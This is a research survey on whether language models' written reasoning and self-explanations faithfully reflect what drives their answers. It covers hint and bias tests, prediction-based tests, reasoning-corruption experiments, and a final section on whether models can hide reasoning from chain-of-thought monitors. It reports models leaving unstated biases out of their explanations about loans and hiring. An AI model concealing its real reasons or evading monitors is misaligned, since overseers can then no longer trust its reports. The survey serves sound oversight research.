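Prompts rarely contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unmentioned influences in ordinary questions by asking for the same comparison both ways round. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example they give, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

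The researchers gave fifteen models 4,834 such pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, leaned towards yes or no on that type of question in general, and made its errors in the same direction. This general lean towards yes or no is the influence that the reasoning leaves out.

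GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%) when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. That low rate is compatible with its 25% disclosure rate for hints. The hint experiments count only cases in which an influence changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including many in which the model may have had no bias strong enough to affect its answers.

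Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the results. Reversing a question may lead the model to recall different facts, and its answer may then really be based on the reasoning it writes. They think this is unlikely to explain all of the results, because models sometimes changed a fact, such as a film's release date, between the two versions of a question to suit the answer. Probes could also partly predict the lean from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

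That method detects only a bias towards answering yes or no. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for other influences. A language model reads a sample of the inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system writes many applications in two versions, with and without the feature, and gives both to the model being tested. It then looks at the pairs in which the decision changed. If the changes go mostly in one direction, by more than chance would explain, the feature has an influence. The system reports it as unmentioned if the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses in those pairs.

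In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence stated that they belonged to a minority religion, or about 92 extra approvals per 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. One applicant's finances were identical in both versions, but the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

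When screening job applicants, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. These effects are small, and a third of the biases found across the tasks had confidence intervals that included zero. The search also covers only features that the first language model proposes. For a tenant's repair request, it might well propose the type of leak but would be less likely to propose the greeting.

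Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Matton and others in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason. Once someone knows that explanations leave out an influence like this, they can try to remove the influence instead of improving the explanations.

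In Luo and colleagues' method, a second model would list the information in the question, delete whatever the explanation did not credit, and put the shortened question to the first model again. Gender could then no longer affect the answer. On questions with planted hints, the method guarantees a perfect disclosure score if the second model makes no mistakes, because any hint that the first explanation left out is gone by the second attempt. The guarantee covers only information that the second model can recognise and delete, so the method would not remove a tendency to answer "no".

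### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues cite hint experiments as evidence that a chain of thought is often an untrustworthy explanation. Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete. They repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then examined those chains of thought in other ways.

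Zaman and Srivastava first sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. When the hint cited a professor, this chance was close to 90% with 16 responses for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the increase with more responses as a sign that the models often leave out the hint only because a single explanation is short and selective.

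This is weak support. If an explanation has any chance of mentioning the hint, more attempts make at least one mention more likely. With a 13% chance on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 89%. Zaman and Srivastava answer that the figure barely rose for hints in metadata or black squares, so more attempts don't automatically raise it. But it would also stay flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints. Also, a user normally reads only one explanation.

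Their second argument is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer. The increase was statistically significant for all three models and all three sets of questions when the original hint had cited a professor. So the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence to the answer, and was not just a justification for a decision already made. (The hint also had a direct effect, which they measured by adding it to the prompt while keeping the reasoning from the plain question.)

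Only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Some of the reasoning they classed as silent may therefore have disclosed the hint. They repeated two of their other tests using only cases where the reasoning contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

Turpin draws a distinction that helps clarify the disagreement. An answer depends partly on the written reasoning and partly on whatever caused the model to write it, and a reader can see only the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava show that the reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, while the hint test shows that the reasoning can leave out its own cause. In the loan example, the argument about debt and income may have determined each decision, but the applicant can't learn from it that a sentence about religion helped determine which argument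 the model made.

Reasoning that leaves out the planted influence may be faithful enough for someone studying how the model gets from that reasoning to its answer. But it doesn't tell a reader what influenced the decision, and calling the explanation incomplete doesn't make it more useful for that purpose.

### What silence and disclosure can establish

When a hint changes an answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out an influence, but the rest of it may still be true and the model may not have been concealing anything. A single changed answer may not show that the hint was responsible, because the correction for chance applies to groups of answers and can't identify which ones would have changed anyway.

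Turpin describes passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because an explanation can mention the planted influence and be wrong about everything else. For example, if a researcher had told Claude 3.5 Haiku that a professor thought 36 + 59 was 95, its explanation could have correctly mentioned the professor and still wrongly described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

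A model that reliably discloses planted hints may not disclose other influences. Most hints are statements that a model can easily quote, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in a tag. The missing greeting in the repair request leaves the model nothing to quote. A model could reliably disclose that a tenant had asked for priority, yet never mention that it treats messages without a greeting as urgent.

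## Use the explanation to predict the model's other answers

A hint test checks for one influence that the researcher chose in advance. A broader test, called a simulatability test, is to give someone the model's explanation and see whether it helps them predict the model's other answers. It should help if it describes the model's criteria correctly. Unlike a hint test, this test works even if hints don't change the model's answers.

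### How to measure the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with two patients whose records differ only in age. A model judges that one has heart disease and the other doesn't. Unless the model answers at random, age made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it. If the explanation for the first patient says that age counted heavily, a reader has reason to expect a different answer for the second, which they wouldn't have if it mentioned only chest pain.

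In the full test, a predictor, usually another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly changed question. It has to predict the model's answer to the changed question, even if that answer is wrong. It guesses first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The researchers then ask the model the changed question and check both guesses.

The guess without the explanation is needed because many of these predictions are easy. Similar patients often get the same answer, so a predictor can do fairly well by expecting no change. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two guesses, and Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

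normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 79 with them. It gained 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A rise from 90 to 93 also gives 30%, because in both cases the explanations removed three in ten errors. If accuracy falls from 70 to 64, the normalised gain is −20%. The measure becomes unstable when the questions are very easy. If a predictor starts at 98 out of 100, one more correct guess gives a normalised gain of 50%.

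### Results for eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families and used five models as predictors. The questions came from seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). The other four were about whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000, whether a bank customer would open a term deposit, and which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

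Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Except in the car dilemmas, the changed question used another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. Editing features one by one can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties whose menopause came after age 40.

All 18 models had a positive gain. The table gives the two extremes and the largest model tested from each of three commercial families, averaged over the five predictors:

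| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The best explanations therefore removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger Qwen models had larger gains, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. A predictor that always chose Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had causes other than inconsistency.

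The averages don't show how much the normalised gain varied between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The label is a little too strong, since it includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, but it fits some cases. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept it on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

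Unlike that example, which looks like a hidden bias, most of the misleading explanations seem to come from the models' trouble describing how they weighed relevant facts. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, and no more common when sex, race or age did.

The models' confidence was also informative, unlike the ball catchers'. Their explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the models rated their confidence as high, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. The small open models showed no consistent pattern. The models seem to have rated their confidence in the answer, not the explanation, so the ratings are an indirect guide at best.

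### What the reader brings

Part of the gain came from predictors less often expecting a change when the model had kept its answer. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without the explanation, and in 12% to 20% with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer sound well founded, even if it revealed no criteria. The two predictors that were most accurate without the explanation gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

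Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that how much explanations help depends on the reader. They used yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy at predicting the model's answers by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. After-the-fact explanations helped slightly more than chains of thought.

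They also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. People's average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each person guessed first without the explanation and then with it, so a second look at the question may have added to their confidence. Still, making people much surer but hardly more accurate is the effect Jacovi and Goldberg warned that plausible explanations could have.

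The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct guess. Accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with added background facts but fell by 2 points on new questions written by GPT-3.5.

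### Explanations written by other models

Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This comparison covered the top three models in each family:

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
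| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than the substitute in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the substitute still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson argued something similar about people, that a stranger could often have given much the same explanation as the person did.

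Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence of privileged access. They point out that the Gemma models write no hidden reasoning, so their advantage can't come from rereading it. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors guessed a model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

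The same result could arise if a model that gives weight to time at the company also tends to write about it, because both tendencies come from the same training. Its explanations would then fit its behaviour better than another model's would, even if it used no information about how it had reached that particular answer. The other model was also a weak comparison, because it was explaining its own identical answer and had not studied the first model. An observer who had seen hundreds of the first model's answers might have done better. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an outside model that kind of help by training it on the same data about the first model's behaviour, and they found no advantage for self-knowledge.

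### Whether the explanation is enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave most of the answer unexplained. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) sets a stricter standard, sufficiency, which requires an explanation to contain enough information to account for the model's output.

In one test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then give it the explanation and ask it to write other inputs that the explanation could also fit. They run the model on these inputs and compare its answers with the original. If the explanation is sufficient, the answers should match.

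Nguyen and colleagues prove that unless an explanation fixes the output completely, it can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the explanation from the housing association's model is that water near wiring is dangerous. If every tenant who reports a leak near wiring skips the greeting, the model marks all their messages urgent and the explanation looks sufficient. But if half of them start with "Good morning", the model marks those messages routine, and the explanation is no longer sufficient.

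The test should be easier for the model when it writes the inputs itself, because they reflect which cases it treats as covered by the explanation. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found the explanations "generally insufficient", and larger or more accurate models did little better.

This doesn't contradict the positive results. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations remove some of a predictor's errors, and even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of them. A short text can't be fully sufficient, so it is more useful to ask whether it names the factors that matter most. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests this by asking models to name their top three factors from a fixed list. It scores each factor's sufficiency by keeping it, removing the other information that can be changed, and counting how often the answer stays the same. It also scores each factor's necessity, or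 how much the answer depends on it. The models' rankings agreed only partly with these scores, and their top three were not reliably the strongest three by either measure.

### When only the wording changes

If a model's report tracks its situation, the report should stay the same when only the description of that situation changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. Whenever they used a tool, they also had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

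One of the tools did nothing, but it was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" and recommended for strain. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The description produced the full drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were instructed to disregard such language and report only their progress on the task.

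These ratings describe a state rather than explain an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations. Some of the drop may also reflect timing, because a model that uses the tool when its rating is unusually high is likely to give a lower rating next. Szeider also accepts that the wording may have changed something inside the models, which the ratings then correctly reflected. Even so, the ratings would mislead someone using them to judge how the task was going, because they fell when there had been no progress.

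### Consistency and inner workings

All of these tests compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine the process that produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests therefore measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model's answers and explanations could agree even if different processes produced them.

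Parcalabescu and Frank also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave very different results for the same models and data. If all of them measured faithfulness well, they should have agreed more. Their own measure compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This gets closer to the model's processing, but they describe it as a measure of consistency too.

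Addition supports their argument, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one would pass a simulatability test. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if it helps an observer predict related answers. Their results are good evidence about prediction, but they can't show that an explanation describes the right mechanism.

Parcalabescu and Frank call consistency necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. Even calling it necessary may be too strong for a single answer, since the model may use a different mechanism for the next one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a wrong prediction may reflect the model's sensitivity to trivial details rather than a false explanation. They recommend measuring that sensitivity separately.

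### Usefulness as a standard

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that researchers should also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could generate arguments for different views. A model could also put the technical output of other explanation methods into plain language, provided someone checks that it hasn't added or distorted anything.

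Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat explanations as arguments to evaluate, whatever process produced them, but they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Both can be right, because an explanation can contain claims about the world and claims about the model. A housing officer can check the claim that water near wiring is dangerous and send an electrician, even if the model never considered the wiring. But before leaving the model to sort messages unsupervised, the officer needs it to be true that the model marked the message urgent because of the wiring.

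Usefulness can't replace faithfulness for that second purpose, and Herrewijnen and colleagues propose it only as a complement. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong, which would be very useful but wouldn't explain anything.

### A false theory that usually works

A good average can mislead, as it does with the ball catchers. Their theory that their gaze goes up and then down was right for four of the five throws that Reed and colleagues asked about, but wrong for the ball that arrives at eye level.

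Suppose that all five kinds of throw are equally common, and that a predictor with no theory would describe the gaze correctly for half of the throws. With the catchers' theory, its accuracy rises to 80%, a normalised gain of 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. No language model in Mayne and colleagues' study came near that figure. Yet the theory is wrong about eye-level throws, the kind a catcher most needs to get right. If those throws were rarer in the test, the theory would score even better.

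A simulatability test should include cases where a plausible but false explanation would give the wrong prediction, and researchers should report the results for those cases separately. For the housing association, these cases would be politely worded reports of gas leaks. A test on a typical week's messages might contain none, and the explanation about dangerous wiring would then probably predict the model's answers well.

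It is hard to know which cases to include. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that looks for them in ordinary conversations. One model flags surprising behaviour in another model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that included a function for picking a random number, with inputs named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". It kept the story a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted".

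Few readers would have guessed either cause, and a table of patients' ages and symptoms contains nothing like them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the edited prompt does not need to predict the result. A housing officer who already suspects the greeting can add one and check the result, so an explanation is most useful to an officer who would never have thought of the greeting.

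## Change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes

Hint tests and simulatability tests leave the explanation as it is and compare it with the model's answers. Researchers can test a chain of thought more directly, because it is part of the model's input when the model produces its answer. They can change the text and see whether the answer changes too, as Dalton did by giving one Olmo checkpoint's reasoning to another.

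*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first four tests in this table. Other researchers later added the last two, which change the model instead of the text.

| Change | Sign that the text matters | What else could produce that sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The answer differs from the one after the full text | Later tokens gave the model more time to compute, whatever they said |
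| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The final answer is wrong | The model copies a stated answer, or loses its way for another reason |
| Reword the reasoning | Accuracy falls | The rewording lost part of the meaning |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes, or accuracy falls | Rows of dots are unfamiliar and disrupt the model |
| Hide one sentence from everything written after it | Later sentences change | The model never met text with such a gap in training |
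| Train the model to unlearn one sentence | The answer changes | The training damaged other knowledge too |

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may not need the written reasoning, or it may work out again whatever the researchers removed.

### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged about four sentences in length.

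The results depended heavily on the questions. On algebra problems, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer 44% of the time, averaged over the different cutoff points, and inserting a mistake changed it 52% of the time. On easy science questions, the figures were 2% and 7%, so the model had apparently settled on most of those answers before it wrote anything. Reasoning could also change answers with little effect on accuracy. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting it short changed 26% of the answers.

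Giving the model dots in place of written reasoning did not improve accuracy, even when there were as many dots as tokens in the longest chain of thought. Extra computing time alone therefore doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Unlike a written step, a dot can't carry an intermediate result. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models benefited from filler tokens, particularly after training designed for it, so the result may not hold for every model.

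Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. This counts against the idea that the model's choice of words carries useful hidden information. The test would not detect information encoded in something that rewording leaves unchanged, such as the order of the points.

### One wrong sum, two possible answers

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, includes one about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, so she sells the other 9 for $18. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and let the model continue.

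If the error carries through, the woman has 10 eggs left and earns $20. The model's reasoning arrived at $20, but its final answer was $18, with no mention of a correction.

Three versions of R1 corrected the inserted error silently in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it silently in 20.1% of cases and openly in 42.7%.

In other cases, an error in the reasoning does change the answer. In one problem from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the written reasoning was altered to use 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

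Phan and colleagues think that the R1 models detect the error internally. The models might instead have remembered the answers from training, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because silent correction persisted on newly written problems. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question before the model gave its final answer, but this is weaker evidence against the models solving the problem again, because the reasoning may have repeated the numbers needed to redo the sum.

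Whether silent correction counts against a model depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning, classes silent correction as unfaithful and following the flaw to a wrong answer as faithful. An essay titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects to this kind of scoring with a thought experiment. An experimenter takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before naming the main language of Paris. If you say "French", you contradict what you were made to say, but your answer is true, and you would never have made the earlier claim yourself.

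The objection is good. When Phan and colleagues did not edit the reasoning, a wrong conclusion preceded a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. Silent correction shows that a model can get an answer without relying on a particular line of text, but not how often the model's own reasoning is misleading.

### Harder questions and stated answers

Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. They also asked models of several sizes to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Reasoning changed the answer less often when the sum was easier or the model was larger. This may be because larger models can answer more questions without writing out their reasoning.

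Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea on newer open models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step and made it continue from there. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
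| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the benchmarks where its accuracy without interference was lower. That accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. On multi-step arithmetic, the rate of following errors reached 64.5%. Question format doesn't fully explain the difference, because within MMLU the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

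A model might also get a hard question wrong after any interruption, without having followed the inserted error. Jia and Mu partly address this by showing that the wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words. Their scoring also exaggerated the differences between benchmarks. Two people checked a random sample and found rates of 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks did not change.

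The third model followed far fewer errors. Its developers had trained it on the output of a reasoning model, which may have taught it to check its steps. How often models correct errors openly is much less certain, because the share of recoveries that counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions to the judge.

An inserted error can also change the model's answer simply because it corrupts a line that states the answer. Solutions in many test sets end with such a line, for example "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B finished solutions with the last third of each corrupted, and accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the last steps had come from that line.

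Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong stated answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. These results seem to conflict with the silent corrections in R1, but Garcia's models were reading someone else's finished solution, while Phan and colleagues' models wrote their own final response and may have redone the sum in it.

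Garcia recommends first asking the model each question without letting it write any reasoning. If it does just as well as with reasoning, its answers will stay the same when the reasoning is corrupted, whether or not it would have used the reasoning on a harder question.

### Hide a sentence, or make the model unlearn it

Cutting reasoning short can miss the sentences that matter most. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

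The reasoning of the model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, first pointed to 20. Its thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. When the researchers stopped the model there and made it answer, the sentence seemed unimportant, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. They also had it write the rest of its reasoning 100 times starting just after that sentence and 100 times starting just before it. The right answer was much more likely when the sentence was included. Across 20 chains of thought, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence by this measure than calculations did.

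Bogdan and colleagues tested which sentences depend on which by stopping the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measuring how its predictions for each later sentence changed. Hiding the sentence in which the model turned to rechecking "20 bits" strongly affected its predictions for a sentence about thirty sentences later, where it identified a disagreement between its two answers. The rechecking was apparently part of how the model reached its answer.

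Hiding a sentence puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, so the researchers compared the results with those from rewriting. The two sets of results correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together. Rewriting also captures indirect effects, so the methods measure slightly different things, but a single link found by hiding a sentence still needs confirmation.

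Neither method removes what the model already knows. If someone deletes "Paris is in France" from the written reasoning, the model can still use that fact. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore changed the model's weights. For each sentence of the reasoning, they trained a copy of the model to be less likely to produce that sentence's main words, while changing the copy's output on other reasoning steps as little as possible. They then asked the copy to answer without writing any reasoning. If unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer, they counted the chain of thought as faithful.

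On one set of science questions, unlearning the reasoning changed the answer for 39.6% of Llama 3 8B's chains of thought and 64.4% of those from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Inserting mistakes changed the answer for only 16.2% and 31.1%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. After unlearning, the models still gave their old answers to about 95% or more of the other questions the researchers checked, so unlearning had fairly little effect on those questions.

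The test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes the questions where it most needs that reasoning. It shows whether the model relies on the same knowledge that the text states, but it can't show that the text itself had any effect. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, an influential sentence only stated the answer. Making a model less likely to write an answer may change its choice even if the sentence gave no reason for it.

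When the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another route to the answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum. They also asked people to rate how well individual sentences supported the answer, and the ratings barely correlated with the sentences' measured influence (0.15).

Zaman and Srivastava applied two of these tests to reasoning that did not mention a planted hint. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many comparisons, and in up to 72% of cases for the larger models they tried. This supports their mediation results.

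### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant that led to it. A chain of thought whose steps affect the answer meets only the second condition, so they call it "causal" rather than faithful. They doubt that current models can reliably meet the third condition, because a network computes many things in parallel and a line of text can follow only one of them. They are concerned about how chains of thought are used in practice. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

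The essay responds that the experiments don't measure faithfulness either, since that would require knowing how the model reached its answer. They test whether the answer depends on the text alone, and either property can be present without the other. A model may settle an easy question at once and then accurately write down how it did so, in which case the text is faithful but has no effect on the answer. Or the text may affect the answer through a hidden code, while the argument a reader sees plays no part.

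The essay also points out that researchers who study activations face the same difficulty, since others can take over when they switch off one component, but they still use their methods. People don't list every influence on their decisions either.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require the written reasoning to match the computation step for step, and they want to keep using it for communication. The essay accepts that written reasoning leaves things out and sometimes misleads, and expects this to get worse if training rewards a model for hiding its reasons. They differ over what a reader should assume before anyone has checked the reasoning. The essay advises readers to "assume good faith and see where it gets you". That suits a researcher looking for leads to test. A doctor reading a model's case for a diagnosis usually can't test it,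 so Barez and colleagues' caution is the better starting point there.

The essay's best argument for reading the written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues also make, is that on long problems the intermediate results have to go through it. This implies that the reasoning should be most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it.

### When the model cannot answer without writing

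*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, a monitor should be able to see what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument. Earlier studies had found misleading reasoning on questions that models could answer without it, so the models may have written it to justify answers they had already reached. That explanation cannot apply when a model needs the reasoning to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues ran experiments that included tests of whether a model could hide its reasoning about a given topic, and monitors caught all or nearly all of the reasoning they were meant to detect.

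Bürger and colleagues object that even if a model needs to write out reasoning to reach an answer, it may not need to mention everything that influences the answer. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, to choose among ten thyroid conditions using patient records. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. Then they deleted one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared many responses with and without it.

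Let p be the share of correct diagnoses when the record includes the item, and q the share when it doesn't. The item must have influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

minimum share influenced = (p − q) / p

If the model is right in 50 of 100 attempts when the patient's sex is included and 40 of 100 when it is left out, at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that detail. This estimate assumes that including the patient's sex doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by other means.

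On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either item to justify the answer, and merely copying an item from the record did not count as using it. For each such failure, the researchers read ten of the responses that did not use the item and agreed with the automated judge every time.

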